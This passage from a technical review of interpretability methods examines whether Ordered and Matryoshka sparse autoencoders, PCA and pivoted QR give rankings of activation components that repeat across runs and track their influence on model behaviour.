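| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The Ordered SAE did best on every measure. The 0.12 for fixed-size Matryoshka SAEs has a standard deviation of 0.67, so a single run could differ greatly from it. The ordinary SAEs matched one another more closely than they matched the true directions, so two runs can learn similar directions that are wrong.

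The low reconstruction error surprised Wang and colleagues, because a stricter loss should make reconstruction harder, so they ran a more controlled test with 32 directions in 16 dimensions. When the directions were about equally common, the Ordered, Matryoshka and ordinary top-K SAEs all reached a stability of about 0.9 against the true directions. The Ordered SAE's orderedness was about 0.5, and its reconstruction error was higher than that of the ordinary SAEs. Only its advantage in ordering carried over from the first test. The researchers set the prefix weights using the true frequencies of the directions, which nobody knows for a real model.

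The second test also showed how an ordered dictionary can reconstruct rare concepts badly and still score well, because their directions add little to the average squared error. Wang and colleagues calculated a separate relative error for each direction, using only the examples where it was active, and gave all the directions equal weight. This measure tracked stability much better than the ordinary error did, but it requires the true directions, so a reviewer can't compute it for a language model.

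### Tests on language models

Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents, with 80 active per token, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B from nine seeds. Orderedness peaked close to 0.8 for the Ordered SAE. For Matryoshka SAEs with fixed block sizes, it was near zero over the first 128 latents, which formed a single block, and about 0.5 after that.

The stability results were more mixed. The Ordered SAE's early latents matched better between runs than those of the Matryoshka SAE with random sizes, but this advantage reversed somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. Over the whole dictionary, the Ordered SAE was less stable than either Matryoshka type. It also reconstructed activations slightly worse, so the researchers compared checkpoints with similar losses.

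Results on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, followed the same pattern, but the Ordered SAE lost its advantage over Matryoshka SAEs with random sizes after only about 128 latents. Fixed-size Matryoshka SAEs were more stable but less well ordered. When one run used activations from the Pile and the other used activations from Dolma, another large text collection, both measures fell by about 0.1 to 0.2.

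Two Ordered SAEs that started from the same seed but trained on different text collections had an orderedness close to 1 over the full dictionary and a stability of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that these scores are high because the later latents had hardly moved from their shared starting values. Comparisons with the starting values support this, because the order of the full dictionary barely changed during training, while that of random-size Matryoshka SAEs changed a lot. Late units in nested dropout have the same problem.

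This may well explain why late latents match so poorly across seeds, but it can't explain the good ordering across seeds, because those runs had no starting values in common. The Pythia runs lasted only 50 million tokens, so longer training might help. A reviewer can measure how far each latent has moved from its starting direction, and should be wary of the part of the list where the latents have hardly moved.

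Undertrained latents may also affect a result that Wang and colleagues count in favour of their method. They inserted latents from a dictionary of 65,536 latents, one at a time, into a dictionary of the same type with 4,096. If an inserted latent improves the reconstruction, it captures something the small dictionary missed.

| Type of SAE | Inserted latents that improved reconstruction | Made it worse | No change |
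|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 21.2% | 5.0% |
| Matryoshka, random sizes | 52.7% | 11.4% | 35.9% |
| Ordered | 33.8% | 64.8% | 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the small Ordered dictionary is more complete. But latents that had barely trained would also fail to improve the reconstruction, and most latents in a 65,536-latent Ordered dictionary are in late positions.

### What the Ordered SAE sorts by

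Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that the Ordered SAE recovers the true latents exactly and sorts them by how often they fire. The theorem assumes that each activation is a sum of at most K true latents with nonnegative strengths, and that any 2K of the latents' directions are linearly independent, so no activation has two different sparse descriptions.

The claim about frequency fails in a small example with two latents that have perpendicular directions and never fire together. Latent F fires on 10% of tokens at strength 1, so its energy is 0.1. Latent S fires on 1% of tokens at strength 10, so its energy is 1.

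| First latent | Error with one latent | Error with both |
|---|---|---|
| F, the more frequent | 1.0 | 0 |
| S, the stronger | 0.1 | 0 |

The loss is lower with S first for any positive weights, although F fires ten times as often. In general, each perpendicular latent reduces the error by exactly its energy, and earlier positions count for more, so the loss is lowest when the latents are in descending order of energy. The last step of the proof is wrong because it assumes that the learned latents are in order of frequency without deriving this from the loss. The synthetic tests couldn't have revealed the problem because they drew every direction's strength from the same distribution, which makes the order by frequency the same as the order by energy.

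An Ordered SAE sorts by energy, so it would rank C last in the toy layer, as PCA does, even though C has a large effect on the output.

The theorem also depends on the lemma that minimising the ordered loss minimises the full dictionary's error too. The proof starts from a case where some error remains and the last latent is active on some token. It multiplies the error on each token by that latent's strength and adds up the products. If the total isn't zero, turning the latent slightly towards it would reduce the error. The proof assumes that the total can't be zero, but it is zero when all the remaining error is on tokens where the last latent is silent, and turning the latent then doesn't reduce the error.

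The lemma itself is false, as another pair of latents shows. Suppose their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, each is active at strength 1 on half of the tokens, and they never fire together. The SAE may use one latent per token, and the two prefixes have equal weight. If the SAE recovers both latents exactly, the error is 0.5 for the first prefix and 0 for the second, so the loss is 0.25. If a single latent halfway between them handles every token, the error is 0.05 for both prefixes, so the loss is 0.05. The ordered loss is therefore lower for one merged latent than for the two true ones.

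This is another case of hedging, in a first block with only one latent. Exact recovery would have the lower loss here if the one-latent prefix had less than a tenth of the weight, so the choice of weights affects which concepts stay separate as well as their order. The evidence for Ordered SAEs is therefore experimental, with no general guarantee.

### Steering antibody models

Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether early Ordered latents are useful. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, they studied p-IgGen, a 17-million-parameter model that generates antibody sequences one amino acid at a time. To make it produce more antibodies that use the gene segment IGHJ4, they used steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations as it generates.

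They began with an ordinary top-K SAE and chose the latents that best predicted IGHJ4. The best one had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.75, compared with about 0.51 for a rule that always answered "IGHJ4". Yet steering with any of the top three had no predictable effect. Two of them fired on amino acids that all human segments of this type share. These amino acids are near the end of the heavy chain, where the segment is, so the latents may have reflected a selection that the model had already made.

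The researchers searched only the first 50 latents of an Ordered SAE. Strengthening latent 12 steadily increased the share of IGHJ4 antibodies (correlation of 0.94 between steering strength and share), while strengthening latent 49 reduced it (−0.98). These latents were active across much of the sequence, which made them harder to interpret but may be why they could influence the choice of segment in time. Early Ordered latents also steered two other antibody models towards a different segment, IGHJ6.

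Haque and colleagues conclude that Ordered SAEs are better for steering and ordinary ones for reading. The comparison changed several things at once, however:

| | Ordinary SAE | Ordered SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per dimension of the activation | 32 | 8 |
| Training sequences | 1,800,545 | 100,000 |
| Active latents | exactly 32 at each position | 32 on average |
| Where the researchers looked | the latents that best predicted the gene | the first 50 positions |

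A dictionary with a quarter as many latents should split concepts less, whether or not it is ordered. The search methods also differed. Looking at the first 50 positions favours broad, high-energy latents, while choosing the best predictors favours specific ones. A cleaner test would train an ordered and an ordinary dictionary of the same size on the same sequences, rank the ordinary dictionary's latents by energy, and try to steer with the top 50 from each.

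## Testing whether a ranking repeats

The top 50 components from one run are worth labelling only if they don't depend much on the texts in the sample or on the random seed. A reviewer can check this by recomputing the ranking with a different sample or seed and comparing the results.

### The procedure

1. Redraw the data. Pick whole documents at random from the original sample, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and recompute the ranking. Repeat this 100 times or more.
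2. If the components come from training, retrain with new seeds, and preferably with the training texts in a new order.
3. Change the corpus, for example from web pages to books.
4. Match the components of each pair of runs by cosine similarity. Neurons keep their numbers and need no matching. For principal components, use the absolute value, because their signs are arbitrary.
5. For the k components that the reviewer plans to read, report the top-k overlap, which is the share whose partners are also in the other run's top k. For each component, report the spread of its rank, such as the range that covers 90% of the runs.

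Two random lists of 50 from a dictionary of 3,072 latents would share fewer than one latent on average, so even a modest overlap is better than chance. The spread of each component's rank across runs shows which positions depend on chance. A reviewer with time for 100 components would almost always reach one that ranks between 20 and 35 in nearly every run, but would often miss one whose rank varies from 60 to 400.

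Studies of SAEs often report a more lenient figure, the share of latents that have a match anywhere in the other dictionary. A latent that falls from rank 10 to rank 2,000 still counts as matched but lowers the top-k overlap. Many of these studies also keep the training texts in the same order for every seed. This isolates the effect of the seed, but Lim, Dasari and colleagues warn in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that it probably makes the runs easier to match.

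### What can change between runs

A low overlap can have three causes, with different consequences for the reviewer.

| What changed | Do the components have close matches? | Are the matches at similar ranks? | Do the top k span the same space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Yes | No | Only if the moves stay within the top k |
| Components | No | – | Yes |
| Subspace | No | – | No |

If only the order of the components changed between runs, the reviewer's notes are still valid, and reading somewhat further down the list may make up for the change. If the components changed but the space they span didn't, labels for single components don't carry over, though findings about the whole group may. If the space changed too, the findings may apply only to one run.

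We can compare two k-dimensional spaces by taking k perpendicular directions that span the first and averaging the fraction of each one's squared length that lies in the second. The average is 1 for identical spaces and about k/d for random ones in d dimensions, or 0.065 for 50 directions in GPT-2. The test becomes useless for long prefixes, because any 768 linearly independent latents span GPT-2's whole space.

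### How far principal components can turn

For PCA, the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far a small change in the data can turn a component. Let S be the covariance matrix from one sample and S + E the matrix from another. The size of the perturbation, ‖E‖, is the largest difference between the two samples' variances along any single direction. If θ is the angle between the two versions of component j, then

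sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap

where the gap is the distance from λ_j to the nearest other eigenvalue of S. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) interprets ‖E‖ as noise and the gap as the strength of the signal. The original theorem needs a gap between eigenvalues of both matrices, while the version in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) needs only a gap within S.

Suppose the perturbation is 0.1. If the first two eigenvalues are 100 and 9, as in the toy layer, the gap is 91 and the sine is at most 0.2/91 = 0.0022, so the first component turns by no more than about an eighth of a degree. If the eigenvalues are 9.0 and 8.8, the bound is 0.2/0.2 = 1. Every sine is at most 1, so the theorem doesn't limit how far the component can turn.

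In the second case, a perturbation of this size could lower the first variance to 8.9 and raise the second to 8.9, and PCA would then return arbitrary axes in their plane. A slightly larger one could swap the two components. But the plane itself changes little if the next eigenvalue is far away. For a pair of components, the factor 2 in the formula becomes 2√2, and the relevant gap is the one between the pair and the rest. If the third eigenvalue is 2, that gap is 6.8 and the plane tilts by at most 2.4 degrees. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) notes that the original theorem is about subspaces in order to avoid trouble with repeated eigenvalues. A reviewer can likewise treat components with nearly equal eigenvalues as one group.

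The theorem is strict because it covers the worst possible perturbation. Tran and Vu (2025) calculate in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* that the classical bound guarantees a sine below 0.01 only if the gap is about 157 times the perturbation. They develop bounds for smaller gaps by accounting for how the perturbation interacts with the eigenvectors. A component with no guarantee may still be stable in practice, and redrawing the data can reveal this.

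### How precisely a sample measures variance

The order can also change because variances estimated from a finite sample are imprecise. For Gaussian data and n independent tokens, the standard error of an eigenvalue is about λ√(2/n) if it is well separated from the others. With 10,000 tokens, the toy layer's first two variances are 100 ± 1.4 and 9 ± 0.13, so A and B won't change order. If two independent directions had true variances of 9.0 and 8.8, the estimated difference would have a standard error of 0.18, and the second direction would have the higher sample variance about 13% of the time.

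Real tokens aren't independent. A document about tax law has hundreds of tokens that are all high on a legal direction, and together they provide much less information than the same number of tokens from separate documents. If each document has m tokens, and the squared strengths of two tokens from the same document have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

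With 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each and a correlation of 0.05 between tokens in the same document, the million tokens give about as much precision as 20,000 independent ones. The standard error of an estimated variance of 9 is then 0.09 instead of 0.013. The procedure redraws whole documents because redrawing single tokens would treat them as independent and make the ranking look far more precise than it is.

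The Gaussian formula also fails for components that fire rarely. In 10,000 independent tokens, C fires about ten times, give or take three, so its measured variance has a standard error of about 32%, but the formula would give 1.4%. Redrawing documents captures this uncertainty too, but a component that never fires in the original sample can't appear in any redraw, so finding it requires new text.

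### When near-duplicates trade places

Pivoted QR has a similar weakness when two neurons have nearly equal norms. In the earlier example, neuron 1 has activations (3, 0, 0) and neuron 2 has (2.9, 0.1, 0), and the procedure ranks the four neurons 1, 3, 4, 2. Suppose neuron 1's activation on the first token fell from 3 to 2.9. Its norm would then be 2.900, just below neuron 2's 2.902, and the order would become 2, 3, 4, 1.

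A change of about 3% in one number moved neuron 1 from first place to last. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.8, and their top two have only neuron 3 in common. A reviewer would still learn nearly the same thing from either list, because neurons 1 and 3 span the same plane as neurons 2 and 3, and the first neuron in one list points only two degrees away from the first neuron in the other.

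The fix is to group near-duplicates and count each group as one entry before calculating the overlap. Another option is to measure, on a common set of tokens, how well the neurons selected in one run predict those selected in the other.

Recording the runner-up at each step also helps. If the runner-up is close in norm to the winner but unrelated to it, it will normally be picked next, so swapping the two moves each neuron by only one place. If the two are near-duplicates, whichever one loses drops far down the list.

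### How far SAEs agree across seeds

Unlike PCA and pivoted QR, SAE training can give a different dictionary for every seed. In 2024, Braun and colleagues compared two seeds, which also determined the text sample, and reported that their training was robust.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose then found much less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired latents one to one and counted a match if the encoder and decoder vectors gave the same pairing, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, 42% of latents matched, and 30% matched in dictionaries of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. The earlier studies had used smaller dictionaries and a different type of SAE, which penalises activation strength instead of fixing how many latents are active.

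Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a more encouraging average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents in top-K SAEs on Pythia-160M. These dictionaries did agree better, with about 83% of pairs above 0.58, though an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents matched. The dictionaries had half as many latents as the Pythia dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose and came from a different part of the network. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most agreement, so a reviewer who picks settings for other reasons should expect less agreement.

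Agreement was much better for latents that fire often.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The components that repeat least are therefore the rare ones, which may matter most to someone looking for an unusual failure.

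Good reconstruction is weak evidence that another training run would learn the same dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of latents strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

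How often latents recur across runs also depends on how many are active per token. In small dictionaries on Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents recurred in both of two other runs when 64 were active per token, 56% when 128 were active, and 3% when 256 were. With 256 active, most latents hardly ever fired, but even among the others only about 16% recurred.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-K SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for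 their lower firing frequency.

The unstable latents seem mainly to be different directions within a subspace that stays the same across runs. Their directions occupied fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the leading directions of that space in one run described the unstable latents of other runs well. In a synthetic test, 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding into a small subspace can cause instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable latent. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

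A reviewer who has only one training run can estimate which latents would recur in others. Lim and colleagues did this with a classifier that used six statistics from a single run, including firing frequency and the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier scored the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. Surprisingly, latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Matched pairs also fired on largely the same tokens, so the crowded latents weren't just matching whatever was nearby. The classifier transferred well to larger Pythia models and less well to GPT-2, where it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics.

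### Whether agreement should be a requirement

Researchers disagree about how much instability matters. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a practical way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Many latents that appeared in only one of their runs had accurate descriptions, so a single run misses things that another would find. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, partly supports this view. Matched latents had an average similarity of only about 0.35 across SAE seeds, but a measure of where causal influence lies was stable when the researchers retrained the underlying networks.

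Song and colleagues argue that agreement between runs should be a standard requirement, because without it researchers have to relabel latents after every training run and can't replicate circuits that others build from those latents. They accept that exploratory work can use a single run, but want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measured consistency. They answer the objection that higher-level mechanisms matter more than individual latents by saying that mechanisms built from unstable parts are hard to validate.

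Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, and automatic tests still gave high scores to descriptions of the SAEs' latents. Stability across seeds clearly distinguished this network from the trained one. A convincing description is therefore not enough to show that a latent reflects something the model has learned, which is a strong reason to check whether results repeat across seeds.

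However, low agreement between runs doesn't prove a dictionary is wrong. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, its similarity to the true features was 0.95 but its similarity to SAEs from other runs was only 0.77, because different runs learned different near-copies of the same features.

Reviewers need a second run to assess a claim that the top 50 latents are the model's most important ones. They don't need one to assess a claim that changing a direction reliably changes the model's behaviour, because that result stands even if no other run finds the same direction.

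Requiring agreement can also favour less accurate dictionaries. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs with a penalty on strengths had almost no unstable latents but explained only 83% of the variance, while top-K SAEs explained 89% at about the same sparsity. Song and colleagues instead found that top-K SAEs agreed better than penalised ones, so knowing an SAE's type doesn't replace measuring its stability.

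### Massive activations at the top of the list

Delisle and Tan found that, in many models, the most important latents recur across training runs less often than randomly chosen ones. One might expect them to recur more often, because the model and its data should determine them most firmly. Delisle and Tan trained top-K SAEs with several seeds on the middle layers of ten models, and ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. In the five worst-affected models, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

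The cause is massive activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance on the first principal component. The component is stable, but a top-K SAE has infinitely many ways to represent it. Suppose the component points along (1, 0, 0) and an activation is (100, 0, 0). One run may use a single latent in that direction. Another may use two latents, (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each at strength 100, whose sideways parts cancel. A third may use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). All three reconstruct the activation perfectly, but each latent in the second run has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each latent in the third.

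Delisle and Tan call such partly aligned latents "tiles". Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active latents, and at most 2.6% of these tiles had a match in another run.

The example also explains why tiles rank so high. Removing the first latent of the second run changes the reconstruction to (50, −87, 0), which has a large sideways error along an axis where the true activation is zero. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top 50 latents, and this caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by removing the whole latents. Much of a tile's apparent importance therefore comes from how the SAE splits the signal rather than from a concept the model uses.

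Over the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and repeatability, which is consistent with the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that stable latents generally matter more. The reversal affects roughly the first 150 latents, which a reviewer reads first.

### The correction and its results

The simplest correction is to drop the tiles from the ranking without changing the SAE. Delisle and Tan excluded every latent whose squared cosine similarity with the first component was at least 0.01, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of active latents.

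Their other correction, which they call bypass, requires retraining. They subtract the first component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the output. The table shows the share of latents with a match in another run.

| Model | First component's share of variance | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 without tiles | Top 50 with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
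| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 6% | 78% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 40% | 91% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 95% |

The correction changed little in the two Gemma models, which didn't have the problem. It is also unnecessary at layers where no component dominates. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first component held 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 already had a match. SAEs that penalise the size of the strengths were largely unaffected in every model tested, with 95% to 100% of the top 50 matching. The penalty discourages tiles because they need more total strength. In the example, the two latents need a total of 200, while one aligned latent needs 100.

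Bypass also made the SAEs more accurate. Reconstruction error outside the first component fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstructions damaged the model's predictions 44% less than it did without bypass.

The corrected rankings were more useful for changing the models' behaviour, though often not by much. Delisle and Tan selected five latents from each ranking's top 50 and tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are" by copying those latents' strengths from another sentence. Latents from the original rankings never caused the switch in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With tiles removed from the rankings, the success rates were 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was about 65% with or without the correction.

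The top latents also became easier to describe in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models tested, but harder in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A reviewer should therefore check for a dominant component before applying either correction.

The way a latent is removed also affects whether a ranking repeats. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's positive strengths with other positive values from the same latent, instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match without any correction, compared with only 28% in Pythia-1.4B. Leaving the first token out of the loss used for ranking raised GPT-2's share from about 6% to 70%. These changes take less compute and are worth trying, but success in one model is weak evidence that they will work in another.

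### How 99.96% can hide a third

Massive activations also distort the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The two figures are consistent because so little of the variance is outside it:

| Part of the activations | Share of variance | Unexplained within that part | Contribution to total error |
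|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 99.888% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Everything else | 0.112% | 33% | 0.037% |

The total error understates the error in the other components by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), where w is the first component's share of the variance. The factor is about 890 in Qwen, 32 in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B. The other components hold most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another, so a reviewer should ask for the variance explained outside the first component as well as the total.

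Published dictionaries vary a lot in this respect. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the first component was typically about twice the total error. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the two errors typically differed by only 2% to 5%, partly because of how their developers normalised the activations or selected tokens.

### Repeatable and still wrong

A ranking can pass all of these tests and still put the wrong components first. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on strengths to their top-K SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. But 73% of those latents were still partly aligned with the first component. They may not all be tiles, because the penalty also raised the number of latents aligned to this degree from 65 to about 1,300. The high match rate doesn't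 show whether the top 50 describe content or mostly reconstruct massive activations.

Repetition removes errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that every run makes. If the corpus contains no examples of a behaviour, every seed will miss it. If the measure of importance is poor, every run will apply the same poor measure. In the toy layer, ranking by variance gives the order A, B, C in nearly any large sample, with perfect overlap and no spread in the ranks, even though C has a large effect on the output.

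## Testing whether variance tracks influence on behaviour

The toy layer is designed to exaggerate the gap between variance and influence. Only experiments can show whether variance misleads someone reviewing a real network.

### The test

1. Measure the variance of every component over a sample of text and rank the components by it.
2. Ablate one component by fixing its strength at its average, run the rest of the model, and record how much the output changes. Restore the component and do the same for each of the others.
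3. Rank the components by this damage.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two rankings. For the k components that the reviewer plans to read, also compute the top-k overlap and compare it with chance.

If the output changes in proportion to a component's strength, the damage has a simple form:

mean squared change in output = variance × sensitivity²

where sensitivity is the change in output per unit of strength. In a real network this holds only approximately, and better for small changes than for large ones. Variance gives the right order if all the components are about equally sensitive. It gives the wrong order if the low-variance components are sensitive enough to make up for their small size, as in the toy layer.

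| Component | Variance | Sensitivity | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 9 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| C | about 0.009 | 2 | 0.036 |

The damage ranking is B, C, A, and its rank correlation with the variance ranking is −0.5. Averaging the absolute change instead of the squared change would put A ahead of C, so the test's result also depends on how the reviewer measures damage.

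### An old warning from regression

Statisticians had already met this problem in principal component regression, which predicts an outcome from the principal components of the data instead of the original variables. Analysts often drop the components with low variance. Ian Jolliffe warned against this in 1982, giving examples from real data in which low-variance components were important predictors.

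Suppose income and spending each have a variance of 1 across households, in suitable units, and a correlation of 0.98. The first principal component is their sum, with 99% of the variance, and the second is their difference, with 1%. Saving is income minus spending, so the second component predicts it perfectly and the first doesn't predict it at all. PCA's ordering doesn't reflect this because PCA doesn't use the figures for saving.

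The experiments below suggest that the useful signals in a neural network's activations often don't have the most variance. There may be more reason to expect them to in a network than in a table of households, because training shapes each layer's activations so that later layers can use them.

### Two features with equal roles

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary inputs, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The remaining inputs were noise. The networks learned to compute both features perfectly on new examples.

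The researchers then looked at the last layer before the outputs, where a network has already computed both features and only has to turn them into outputs. They measured each feature's share of the variance by using its value to predict the activations with a linear regression. A follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only around 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the examples form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature has no clear influence. Even single neurons that carry information about the hard feature tend to respond more to the easy one.

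Erasing either feature would reduce one of the network's two answers to guesswork, so a damage ranking would rank them equally. But a reviewer who read only the top components would conclude that the network does one simple thing. The formula shows how features with different variances can have equal influence. If the easy feature has ten times the variance, its signal is about 3.2 times as large. To give equally confident answers, the output layer has to weight the hard feature's signal about 3.2 times as heavily. This difference in sensitivity cancels the difference in variance.

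Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its variance kept growing long after, especially while they were improving fastest on the hard one. When the researchers trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A feature's variance also depends on how common it is in the training data and on its position in the output. Transformers represent features more strongly when they output them earlier in a sequence. These factors change a feature's variance without making the network's answers depend any less on it.

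The rest of the gap comes largely from the many ways to compute a nonlinear feature. A network can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or by checking for the first without the second and for the second without the first. The two methods produce different intermediate signals, and a regression on the final answer misses much of these signals. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with every possible combination of the hard feature's four inputs. This didn't close the gap by itself, but the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and the hard feature sometimes came out slightly ahead. A reviewer of a language model can't make the same correction, because it requires knowing in advance which feature to look for and which inputs it depends on.

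The biases appeared across several architectures and training algorithms, but some combinations of architecture, algorithm and task shifted or reversed them. A reviewer therefore can't correct the ranking by reversing it. The researchers used small networks and artificial tasks so that they would know the right answer.

Ablation doesn't fully solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to ablate with tools such as PCA, regression or clustering. These tools favour high-variance signals, so researchers may never test a lower-variance one.

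### Computing on encrypted signals

In principle, variance can be completely unrelated to influence on behaviour. *Representation biases* gives the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

A simple version works for adding digits. Someone can encrypt 3 by adding a secret random digit, say 9, and keeping the last digit of the result, which is 2. Encrypting 4 with the secret digit 5 gives 9. The computer adds the two encrypted digits to get 11 and stores the last digit, 1. Anyone who knows the secrets can subtract 9 and 5 from 1 to get −13, then add 20 to get the right answer, 7. Whatever the true digits are, each stored digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the true digits explain none of the variance in the stored digits. Fully homomorphic schemes extend this to arbitrary calculations.

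The encryption example shows only that there is no general guarantee that the variance of a system's activations will reveal everything the system computes with. It does not imply that language models encrypt their activations. Such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

### Cutting GPT-2 down to its leading directions

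*Variance Is Not Importance* restricted GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 to their leading principal components and measured how well the model still predicted text. The last column gives the rise in the model's average loss, calculated as the increase in the logarithm of perplexity.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 |
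| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |

Removing the last 0.1% of the variance triples perplexity. A reviewer who has read the components with 95% of the variance therefore can't claim to have covered anywhere near 95% of what the model does.

The table is much weaker evidence that the order is wrong. Showing that would require another eight directions that did better than the top eight, and the table doesn't include that comparison. Massive activations on a few tokens also account for most of GPT-2's variance, so the first few directions may capture little about ordinary tokens. The damage may also build up over several blocks, since the same paper found that errors from replacing successive blocks accumulate.

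The paper's other evidence comes from Mistral 7B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. The paper used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for strongly correlated directions in two sets of data, to identify the 128 directions that best predicted the last block's output. It then compared these with the 128 leading principal components. The two groups of directions overlapped by 4%, and the paper concludes that high-variance directions are "96% uncorrelated" with predictive ones.

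The 4% overlap between the predictive directions and the principal components is misleading because it depends mostly on the number of directions. Two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap by 128/4,096 on average, or about 3%. With 2,048 directions in each set, the average would be 50%. An overlap of 4% therefore means the two sets are about as related as random ones. This could be because variance tracks influence poorly, but a poor estimate of the predictive directions would give the same result. The paper fitted its methods on 8,192 tokens. With 4,096 variables on each side, canonical correlation analysis can find nearly perfect correlations in a sample of that size even if the data are pure noise. The paper used a standard correction, but it's unclear whether it was strong enough. The predictive directions also did only 23% better than the principal components at predicting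 the last block, so the principal components were still useful.

A third result contradicts the paper's conclusion. The paper defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity, which is the formula above without the square. It then added noise of the same size along each of GPT-2's 768 principal components and found that sensitivity was approximately uniform. If that is right, importance is proportional to variance, and ranking directions by variance is correct. The paper concludes instead that importance is spread broadly over the directions, but variance is highly concentrated, and multiplying it by a constant leaves it just as concentrated.

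Adding noise may have been the wrong test, because the noise was only 1% of the size of the activation and removing a leading component is a much larger change. The paper also averaged over tokens, which could hide directions that matter greatly on only a few tokens. It would be more informative to ablate each of the 768 directions separately and compare the damage with that direction's variance.

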